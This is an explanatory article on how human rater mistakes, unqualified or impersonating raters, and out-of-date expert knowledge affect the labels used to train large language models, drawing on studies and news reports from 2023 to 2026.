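# Human Rater Error and Its Effect on AI Training Data

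## How human judgements become training data, and what counts as an error

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way, but pre-training alone does not make it a good assistant. To make its answers useful, developers also use a far smaller amount of material that people produce for the purpose by writing answers, choosing between answers and drawing up marking schemes. A person paid to do this is a rater (also called an annotator or labeller), and each recorded judgement used in training is a label.

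Some of these labels are wrong. A rater may lack the knowledge to judge an answer, rely on knowledge that is out of date, or be tired by the two-hundredth item of the day. A model that learns a wrong drug dose from such a label can repeat it to everyone who asks, whereas a pharmacist who makes the same mistake misinforms one customer.

### Three routes from a judgement to a model

The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult is 4 grams, or eight 500-milligram tablets, spread over 24 hours. A rater's judgement about this limit can reach a model in three ways, and a mistake looks different in each.

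The most direct way to turn human judgement into training data is to have a rater write a good reply to a question. The developer then adjusts the model to make those words more probable when the question comes up. The reply is called a demonstration, and the procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate whatever the rater writes, so if the rater types 6 grams, training pushes the model towards 6 grams. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, credit this stage with teaching a model to follow instructions and to write in the expected style and format. They also note that good written answers are slow and expensive to collect, that a fixed set of them does not keep up with changing needs, and that for qualities such as tone or politeness nobody can write down the one correct reply.

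The second route uses comparisons, because comparing two answers is usually easier than writing one. The model produces two replies to the paracetamol question, and a rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a separate reward model, which predicts, as a number, how highly raters would score any given answer. The main model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the main model towards replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its fine-tuned starting point. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, leaves out the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. Raters' mistakes enter the training under both methods.

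A preference label holds very little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to chatbots. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. They may have known the right name, liked the longer answer, or liked the caveat, and the label would be the same in each case. Telling these explanations apart requires many other comparisons.

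Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that the chosen answer is often just the best of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong. If the model offers 6 grams and 10 grams, a careful rater picks 6 and has made no mistake, though 6 grams is still over the limit. The strength of a rater's preference can also be lost. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked it on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model. Lambert notes that other projects do the same.

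On the third route, an expert writes each question together with an answer key, so nobody needs to look at the model's answers during training. The key can be a stored correct answer ("4 grams in 24 hours"), a test that a piece of code must pass, or, for more open tasks, a list of scoring criteria called a rubric. A rubric for the paracetamol question might require the reply to state the ceiling, give the minimum gap between doses, and warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The model makes many attempts, software marks each one against the key (for a rubric, the marker is often another language model), and training reinforces the attempts that pass. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because one key is used to mark every attempt at its question, a wrong dose in the key fails every correct attempt and rewards every attempt that arrives at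 the same wrong number, whereas a demonstration with the wrong dose is one bad example among thousands.

### Who does the rating in 2026

The first popular chatbots learned from people mainly by the first two routes. Thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote example answers and scored the models' replies. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train the models that displaced them, explains why the work changed. Models trained on such scores learned to sound clever but remained too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. A financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test. To create one, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what doing their jobs well involves.

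One worker in that feature, who goes by the pseudonym Katya, had lost her living in content marketing to AI. She joined a project run by Mercor, a recruitment platform that became a supplier of training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. After that project folded, Mercor soon moved her from writing these demonstrations and answer keys to a different project, where she scored real users' conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

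Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the people who work through Mercor and its rivals Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* adds medical doctors and PhD holders, who grade models' answers. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now takes in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training work, up from $550 million.

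Companies still hire generalists, though. Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants need a finished or current master's course, or a good first degree and two or three years' experience, in almost any field. More routine work continues too. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who anonymised images and flagged incorrect language in Urdu and English for Invisible Technologies, which paid by the task. A buyer who hears that "experts" made a dataset therefore learns little without also knowing who worked on which items and whether their expertise fitted the task. Outsiders know even less. Some developers now use AI models to make the comparisons, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and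 AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown.

### What counts as an error

When two raters give the same item different labels, often neither has made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines a label as an error if the rater gave it for an invalid reason. Researchers call differences that rest on valid reasons human label variation. In the study, raters took 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, including their own. The 500 items required 7,732 judgements on 1,933 explanations.

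Ordinary labels don't include the rater's reasons, so four different situations can look the same in the data. The paracetamol question can produce all four.

In the first case, a rater prefers an answer that puts the limit at 6 grams to one that puts it at 4. This is a factual mistake, not a matter of the rater's tastes or values, and a pharmacist could show why it is wrong. Such mistakes still vary in gravity. On graded scales, *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes labels that are one step off from labels that are far off, because the harm depends on the size of the error as well as on whether the label is wrong.

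Suppose both answers say 4 grams, but one is a single sentence and the other takes half a page and adds advice about alcohol and liver disease. One rater prefers the first and another prefers the second. They differ in taste, and neither is wrong. On more sensitive subjects, raters differ in their values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters disagreed about whether a model should refuse to help design a video game in which the player overthrows the US government.

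Raters sometimes have to choose between two answers when they have no preference. For example, the answers may be identical except that one opens with "Hello" and the other with "Hi there". If the form doesn't allow ties, as on a scale with an even number of points, a rater who doesn't care must still pick one. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from opinion polling. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that when the same people were asked the same question months apart, their answers on several political issues barely correlated. People without an opinion answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have real and stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, but they worry about abstract or value-laden questions,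 such as whether a reply is politically neutral. They also describe a middle case, in which the rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Such a preference carries some information, but a change of wording or order may reverse it.

Finally, the instructions may tell raters to choose "the safer answer". One rater takes this to mean the answer with the lower dose, while another takes it to mean the one with the accurate dose and the fuller warning. Both follow the instruction as they read it. The word "helpful" causes the same problem on a larger scale. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may read it as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as practical enough to act on. Asking the same rater twice will not expose the problem, because each rater will apply their own reading consistently.

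Only the mistake about the dose is plainly an error. Researchers differ on how to classify the last case, the misunderstood instruction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists misunderstood instructions among the causes of annotation error, along with sloppiness and interface faults. That is fair if the instruction was clear, but otherwise the fault lies with whoever wrote it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sensibly treats unclear guidelines as a defect to fix by rewriting them. It is useful to keep the cases apart because each needs a different remedy. Better raters make fewer factual mistakes, and a tie button helps when raters have no preference. Rater training cannot and should not make everyone like short answers, so the developer has to decide whose taste the model will be trained to match.

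Developers who collect several labels for each item often keep the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise, whether or not they are errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption that such disagreement is noise on two public datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, an underspecified question in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%.

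*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to "pure annotation error", but this category covers pairs in which an answer contained a mistake. A rater who chose that answer may have missed the mistake, or may have seen it and minded it less, so the last two figures are not rates of rater error. Sorting disagreements by cause also takes judgement, and three of the researchers who did it independently on a sample agreed only moderately. A study of disagreements also cannot detect pairs on which every rater overlooked the same mistake. The figures do support the narrower claim that most disagreements over preferences in these datasets involve something other than a wrong fact.

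A second analysis points the same way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the VariErr sentence pairs using two definitions of error. When any departure from the consensus label counted as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of the labels. When only labels that the raters themselves rejected on rereading two months later counted as errors, the effect reversed, and ambiguous items had odds of error about a third lower. Many of the apparent errors on ambiguous pairs were therefore readings that the raters still stood by.

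### Random, systematic and correlated errors

The remaining cases are real mistakes, and the most useful thing to know about them is how they are distributed. A random error is unrelated to the content of the item or to other raters' mistakes. It can happen when a rater's attention lapses or a finger slips. Chew and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, which a rater marks true on one occasion and false on another. The rater knows the answer and will usually get it right.

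A systematic error recurs on the same kind of item. In another of their illustrations, a rater without medical knowledge sees the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures and marks it as false both times. A rater who does not know that cold remedies often contain paracetamol will approve every answer that fails to warn about it, and more labels from that rater will not help. Systematic errors can also come from sources other than ignorance. Lambert describes raters who are swayed too much by the opening of an answer, or who favour long or flattering answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people who check the output of a model more capable than themselves can err systematically because of their own biases.

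Errors are correlated when several raters tend to make them on the same items. An odd habit unique to one rater causes systematic but uncorrelated errors, which colleagues labelling the same items can outvote. If the colleagues share the habit, because they had the same training or trusted the same outdated leaflet, the majority chooses the wrong label. Xu and Jurgens (2026) make this point in *Beyond Consensus* about complex tasks, where the raters who know the subject well may be outnumbered.

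Whether raters make the same mistakes can matter more than how often each rater is wrong. Suppose eleven raters each choose between two answers on every item, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently and at random. Their majority vote will be wrong on only about 8% of items. Now suppose the raters in a second group are each wrong just 10% of the time, but always on the same items. Their majority vote will be wrong on 10% of items, however many such raters are added. Raters in the second group always agree with one another, while any two raters in the first agree on only 58% of items, so a manager who judged quality by agreement alone would choose the second group even though its majority vote is less accurate.

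Xu and Jurgens separate random from systematic sources of disagreement because only the systematic ones give a model a pattern to learn. Random mistakes about paracetamol follow no pattern, so with enough other labels a reward model can still be roughly right. If raters always approve answers without the warning about cold remedies, the reward model learns to give the warning no value. The main model, which trains to score well with that reward model, is then not rewarded for including it.

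Correcting random errors by vote takes several labels per item, and many datasets have only one. An answer key is a single judgement, so a random error in it affects how every attempt at that question is marked. Chew and colleagues also cite work by Cornelia Gruber and others, who showed that training on error-prone labels can bias a model systematically even when the individual errors are random.

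The VariErr data only partly show how real mistakes divide between these types. Departures from the consensus label varied much more between items than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the statistical model's scale), though the second figure is rough because there were only four raters. The departures were concentrated on particular items, which would not happen if they were all random. Because the analysis treated the consensus label as the truth, it could not count the items that most raters got wrong together.

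## Hiring raters who can judge the work

Raters who share a gap in their knowledge tend to make the same mistakes, so hiring more people like them and taking a majority vote will not correct those mistakes. A company that wants someone to check its model's answers about drug doses should pay pharmacists. But companies usually buy the work from a supplier that recruits thousands of people over the internet, and the person comparing two answers about paracetamol may never have studied pharmacy.

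### How unqualified people come to label specialist work

Sometimes nobody checks a worker's qualifications. A well-documented case is Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped to train Google's AI systems. The work often required an advanced degree. Internal documents obtained by the business magazine Inc. describe a flood of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, which was the staff's term for gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated with ChatGPT. Landymore relays former workers' accounts to Inc. in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. A manager who had reviewed contributors' work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that "there were no verification checks". Scale's allocations team once "dumped 800 spammers" on that manager's team. Many spammers collected pay for nonsense, and some used a VPN, which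 hides a user's location, to come back after reviewers caught them.

Scale rejects this account. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) reports that Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne told Inc. the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything went to customers. How much spam reached Google remains unclear. But a filter that catches gibberish won't catch a fluent, mistaken answer from someone who lacked the degree, and such answers are the harder problem for whoever buys the data.

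Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) describes two cases at Mercor, a recruitment platform that became a data supplier. Former employees said that the manager of Mercor's account with Anthropic had recruited a brother and father as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor's spokesperson said that the company had recovered the money and that customers had lost none. Staff also suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to pass the identity checks. The first case was a fraud over bonuses and the second remains a suspicion, so neither proves that anyone labelled data wrongly. They do suggest that people can be listed as experts without having much expertise.

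Even a genuine credential doesn't help the buyer if someone else does the work. Platforms set pay by the worker's country, so a contractor in Kenya can earn far more through an account that belongs to someone in Canada. Scale's response to the spam may have increased demand for such accounts. According to Landymore, its memos called for turning away or removing contributors from several countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a ban also shuts out honest chemists in Nairobi and gives them a reason to borrow someone else's identity.

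The trade in rater accounts is easy to find. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to rater accounts, some real and some fake. Meta then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, one of the undercover reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a dealer with a Kenyan phone number, who began to open an account on Outlier, a platform that Scale owns. The dealer connected through a residential proxy, which made the internet traffic seem to come from a private home in Spain. Outlier sent a code to the reporter's Spanish phone and then asked for photo identification, at which point the reporters stopped. The dealer's method for passing the identity check was to recruit a real person with a real document. The dealer boasted of preparing ten such accounts a day.

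In a second test, the reporters posed as the owner of an account and offered 40% of its earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya negotiated with them. One claimed skills in maths, chemistry and biology, showed them a Canadian account used the week before, and said its owner paid 50%. Another specialised in mathematical problems and had worked on an Italian account.

Sellers have reason to exaggerate. The reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived, so part of the market is fraud on would-be raters, and a count of advertisements is a poor measure of how many labels come from strangers. A borrowed account doesn't always produce bad labels, since the person using it may know more than its owner, but every check on degrees and identity covers only the owner. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly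 investigates flagged accounts, and one self-described coordinator in Kenya did complain that the company had blocked 40 of their accounts.

Many of the screening tests meant to reduce these problems measure the wrong thing. The weakest only ask workers what they know. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or to several. The researchers hired native English speakers through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants. Those who said they had expertise in the English language got 68.5% right, and those who did not got 69.0%. A pilot group of local students, who were not native speakers but had studied the language, got 80.8%. The researchers suspect that Prolific's category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. If so, workers could have mislabeled themselves without lying.

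Reputation is another common filter. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, recruited 300 people for each of its experiments through Prolific. They had to be fluent in English, have an approval rate of at least 99%, and have passed Prolific's test for AI tasks. Filters like these probably select careful workers, but a high approval rate means only that earlier customers accepted the work, and those customers may have been unable to judge it either. When they studied vague answers, the researchers labelled the 100 pairs themselves.

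Even a test on the right subject can let unqualified raters through. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents, containing instructions, training data and other project material, that anyone with the link could open. A candidate who has read a project's manual can find out what its reviewers want without learning the subject. Candidates can also ask a chatbot for answers, and raters use chatbots after hiring too. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that trainers were dismissed for it. People who buy an account that a dealer sells as "ready to task" skip the sign-up checks, because the account has already been through them.

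The last route involves no deception, because the client itself has raters judge work outside their expertise. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, supplies contractors who assess the answers of Google's Gemini models for truthfulness and other qualities. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic instructed them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Then Google had the rule reversed, as TechCrunch reported from internal correspondence. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. They could skip only if much of the prompt or answer was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent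 form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could no longer skip a niche question about cardiology. One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to give the item to someone better.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only what they understand. By Google's account, the ratings were measurements, not training data, so a wrong one would mislead the engineers before it affected the model. The defence is partly reasonable, since nobody needs a medical degree to see that a table is badly laid out. But it depends on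 how Google uses the raters' notes. If Google sets aside a rater's view of the cardiology whenever a note says "not my field", the new rule does little harm. If it averages all the ratings together, the notes have no effect. Google did not explain which it does.

Other raters describe the same experience. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. AWU-CWA is a union and both organisations campaign on behalf of these workers, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figure, but even half that share would be large.

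### How large the gap is

Searching the web did not make up for a lack of specialist knowledge in *GPQA* (2023), a study by Rein, Hou and colleagues. People who held or were working towards PhDs wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

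Guessing alone would give 25%. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random among the four options, the outsiders knew or found only about 12% of the answers even after half an hour of searching, compared with about 53% for the specialists.

The researchers tried to write questions that a search could not answer, so the test shows how wide the gap can get, not how wide it usually is. Anyone can look up the usual limit for paracetamol in a minute. Comparing two answers is also often easier than finding one, at least when one contains a visible mistake. Studies in which lay people and experts assess the same text provide better evidence about ordinary rating work.

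*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings by crowd workers, experts and two AI models on four qualities of a summary: coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. The crowd's ratings did not track the experts' on any of the four qualities. On consistency, the quality closest to factual accuracy, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, while that of Gemma 3, one of the AI models, was 0.65.

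Differences in how the crowd and the experts used the scale explain at least part of the crowd's below-zero score. Most of the summaries were fluent and rarely contradicted their source, and the experts gave them high marks while the crowd spread its marks along the scale. That difference greatly lowers agreement scores, so a score below zero doesn't necessarily mean the crowd preferred bad summaries. On fluency, both AI models also scored below zero against the experts.

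Lay raters may instead have no strong view. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), 238 members of the public compared two sets of AI-written survey statements about political trust and split fairly evenly between them. Most of the 13 experts chose the same set on all three questions. The expert group was small, and a preference about wording is not a fact like a dose. Still, a developer who asked only the public would have concluded that the two sets were equally good.

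Researchers who build tests for AI models sometimes avoid lay raters. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, needed people to spot flaws in multiple-choice questions, and ruled out crowd workers because an earlier study had found that they disagreed with experts on 25% of judgements. Two of the researchers did the work instead and agreed with each other on more than 80%. The tasks were not identical, but if two qualified people can disagree on nearly a fifth of items, crowd workers' lack of expertise can explain only part of that 25%.

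The gap shows up in written material too. *ALFA* (2025) draws on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and members can upload medical credentials to earn an expert tag. The researchers had an AI judge compare each follow-up question that a member had written for a patient with a question from a model. Tagged experts won 50.5% of these comparisons and other members won 35.9%. The two groups were responding to different patients, and the researchers ran the comparison to check the AI judge, assuming that experts write better questions. The result is therefore consistent with an expertise gap but is not independent proof of one.

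### What raters go by when they cannot check the content

A rater who does not know the dose limit still has to choose the better answer, and may judge by what anyone can see, such as its length, fluency, confidence, and whether it cites anything. These cues are reasonable for judging human writers, because people who know a subject often write about it with more assurance. They are much less reliable for judging a language model, which can write an equally polished paragraph whether it gives the limit as 4 grams or 6.

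The studies above show some signs of this. The crowd workers who rated summaries did not separate the four criteria, which is what one would expect if each person formed a single overall impression and used it for all four ratings. Citations may work in a similar way, since few people open them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a system that answers scholarly questions. When its answers came with full citations, only one of the ten deliberately checked them. The others found incorrect citations by chance, which a lay rater is far less likely to do. Some of the specialists worried that plausible fabrications would mislead readers, especially the general public.

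People who know a subject are better able to notice when an answer is vague. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives an example in which one answer offered specific technical detail and the other a broad, superficial list. The researchers, who served as the human labellers, preferred the detailed answer, but the preference models chose the list.

When raters judge answers by appearance, their errors are systematic, because they all see the same appearance. Suppose five people compare pairs of answers in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Two are pharmacists who always choose correctly, and three know nothing about medicines. If those three each toss a coin, the majority is wrong only when all three choose wrongly, which happens on 12.5% of pairs. If they instead always pick the better-written answer, and the wrong answer is better written in half the pairs, each of them is still right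 half the time. But they are now all wrong on the same pairs, so they outvote the pharmacists 50% of the time.

### What a buyer can do about it

The most direct check is to test candidates on items from the actual work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* found a difference of about 12 percentage points in measured accuracy that the workers' own descriptions of their expertise had missed. Someone qualified must first settle the right answers, and the test needs enough items. A short quiz screens out very poor raters but does little to separate adequate ones from good ones. If two raters have true accuracies of 81% and 69%, roughly the figures in that study, and must get at least 15 of 20 items right, the better rater passes 84% of the time and the weaker one 38%. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, the figures are about 95% and 12%.

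A test result also applies only to the person who took the test. Mixing new test items into the daily work gives a buyer some chance of noticing that someone else is using an account. Stricter identity checks are the obvious alternative, but they raise privacy and security concerns. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries on 27 October 2026 over Outlier's tracking and biometric checks. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Suppliers must also protect the data they collect. Mercor (2026) disclosed that it was attacked in late March through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that hackers had altered to steal login credentials.

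Letting raters skip items takes almost no effort to introduce. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of items within their field and 50% outside it, and a third of the items are outside it. They would be right about 77% of the time if they had to label everything. If they could skip the items outside their field, they would be right on 90% of what they labeled, and the skipped third would go back into the queue for someone else. Engadget's report gives no error rates from before and after Google's change, so the case for skipping rests on this sort of reasoning rather than a measured effect.

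Letting raters skip questions can fail for two reasons. First, raters can skip only when they realize they don't know the answer, and someone who sincerely believes that 6 grams is safe will label the item without hesitation. Second, skipping can cost raters money. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. For a rater who isn't paid to wait, skipping a cardiology question may mean losing the fee and going back to waiting, so buyers who want raters to skip honestly should pay them for skipped questions.

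Instead of relying on raters to skip items they can't judge, the developer can route items by field, sending each to people who have passed a test in its subject. This catches the confident mistakes that skipping misses, but it needs a larger pool of raters, because a cardiologist lacks the expertise to judge most tax questions and a fair number of medical ones. Delays are also more likely in narrow fields with few raters.

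One way to limit the expense is to split the rating of each item between raters, as well as dividing up the queue. Google's point about formatting suggests that a generalist can rate the layout and tone while a specialist judges only the content. The study of summaries gives a reason to use separate people rather than just separate boxes on one form, since its crowd workers had a box for each of four qualities and did not distinguish between them.

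Pay for raters varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys, while the median in the survey of American data workers was $15. In September 2025, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who has an interest in the comparison, put his company's average at $95 an hour and that of rivals such as Scale and Surge at about $30. Pay also varies within Mercor. Business Insider spoke to workers on a Mercor project that paid $16 an hour, some of whom had earned up to $60 on earlier projects.

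None of this shows that paying raters more produces more accurate labels. Higher pay presumably attracts people who have other uses for their time, such as practising lawyers, but it also attracts impostors, because a rented account is worth more when it earns a higher rate. The $400 for an hour of the lawyer's time would pay for 26 hours at $15. Those 26 hours may well be the better purchase if the cheaper raters' mistakes are random, but the money is wasted if they all fall for the same well-written error.

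Before committing, a buyer can run a trial to find out which types of question need a lawyer. A lawyer and several generalists label the same hundred items, and the buyer sorts their disagreements by type of question. The buyer then sends the lawyer only the types on which the generalists make the same mistakes. At ten minutes an item, the lawyer's share of the trial costs about $6,700.

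## Keeping raters' knowledge up to date

A specialist can pass every check on identity, degree and skill and still give wrong labels if the field has changed since they studied it. Doctors routinely gave lidocaine after a heart attack to prevent dangerous heart rhythms until research discredited the practice. A cardiologist who missed the change may mark down a good answer for leaving lidocaine out.

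A correct label can also become wrong over time. The Python library pandas, which handles tables of data, once had a function called append for adding rows, but version 2.0 removed it in 2023. A demonstration from 2019 that uses append was correct at the time, but the same code produces an error on a current version.

Both problems put an old fact into the training data, but they need different treatment. Refresher training could help the cardiologist, but it wouldn't fix the 2019 demonstration, whose author may already know that append has been removed. Expired labels can also spoil the checks on raters. Managers often mix gold items, which are questions with trusted answers, into raters' work to test their accuracy. If a trusted answer has expired, raters who give the current answer fail the check, while those who give the old one pass.

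### How far qualified people fall behind

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared doctors of different ages for decades. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. Performance fell with experience on every outcome in 32 of them and on some outcomes in 13. Another 13 found no association, and only two found that more experienced doctors did better on some or all outcomes. In the remaining two, performance rose at first and then declined.

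The results on knowledge matter most for rating, because raters judge text rather than treat patients. Twelve of the evaluations measured knowledge, and in all twelve the older or more experienced doctors knew less. One was a survey of 1,211 cardiologists, internists and family doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in discredited ones such as routine lidocaine. Specialists knew more than generalists, but the age gap remained after the researchers accounted for specialty.

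Half of the twelve studies did not adjust for other differences between the doctors, and several relied on volunteers. Choudhry and colleagues also note that the older doctors had trained before evidence-based medicine became standard, so later generations may not fall behind as much.

A review of newer research, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), found different results. It covers 63 evaluations published between June 2004 and November 2020. More experience was associated with better care, at least in part, in 43% of them and with worse care in 22%, while 35% found no association. The benefit was clearest for safety, particularly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that patients of older surgeons were generally less likely to die. It found some evidence in favour of younger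 doctors in non-surgical care, where it had only three studies.

These reviews conflict less than their totals suggest. Surgeons get better at operating with practice, but that skill doesn't help a rater compare two answers about a drug. Surgery doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. *Factors associated with clinician adherence to guidelines for postpartum care*, a survey in California, found that more experienced clinicians followed the guidelines better. A Taiwanese study of antibiotic prescribing for children found the reverse, with adherence of 87% among doctors under 35 and 45% among those over 55. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) describes the Taiwanese result and a second one that is more useful to buyers of labels. On an American exam for internists, older doctors did worse on questions about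 standards of care that had changed in the previous 30 years, but age made no difference on questions about standards that had not changed.

That exam study is old, and Caddick and colleagues warn that its result may not hold for doctors working today. If it does, older raters are no worse in general but make mistakes on predictable topics. Asking raters about recently changed rules would identify those who are out of date, whatever their age. Rejecting everyone over 50 would lose many good raters and still miss younger ones who haven't read a guideline since qualifying.

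### How fast the facts change

García, Sanabria and their colleagues checked 113 recommendations from four clinical guidelines against newer research. They estimated that 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four. Systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question, also become outdated. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews and found that the median review lasted 5.5 years before its conclusions changed. Significant new evidence appeared within two years for 23% of them.

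Knowledge in some subjects changes much faster. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, kept its COVID-19 advice under continuous review. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) found in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* that its recommendations lasted a median of 739 days before they were updated or withdrawn. Those about drugs lasted 335 days. An earlier analysis of ordinary NICE guidelines found a median lifespan of 60 months. A pandemic is an extreme case, but it shows why one refresher course every five years cannot suit every topic.

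To see what such rates could mean for a rater, suppose that facts in a field have a half-life of 10 years, so half of what is true today will be out of date in ten years. The share still current after *t* years is 2 to the power of −*t*/10. If a rater last studied the field 5 years ago, about 71% of the facts they learned are still current and 29% are stale. The stale share would be 7% after one year and 65% after fifteen. A 10-year half-life is plausible for medicine, since the 19% loss in three years in the guideline study implies almost exactly that figure.

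The example assumes that the rater has learned nothing since and that every fact is equally likely to change. Working doctors do pick up some changes, and anatomy changes far less than drug treatment. Even if 29% of a rater's knowledge is stale, that doesn't mean 29% of their labels are wrong, because a stale fact can affect a choice between two answers only if it bears on a difference between them.

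### Why colleagues share the same stale facts

People who trained in the same years learned from much the same textbooks and teachers. When a rule changes after they qualify, those who miss the change are left with the same wrong answer. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their results is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" in training and may not update them regularly. Their review included a survey of 1,010 lung specialists and chest surgeons. Those trained before 1980 were more likely to underestimate how long lung cancer patients survive, and less likely to believe in chemotherapy where its value was well established.

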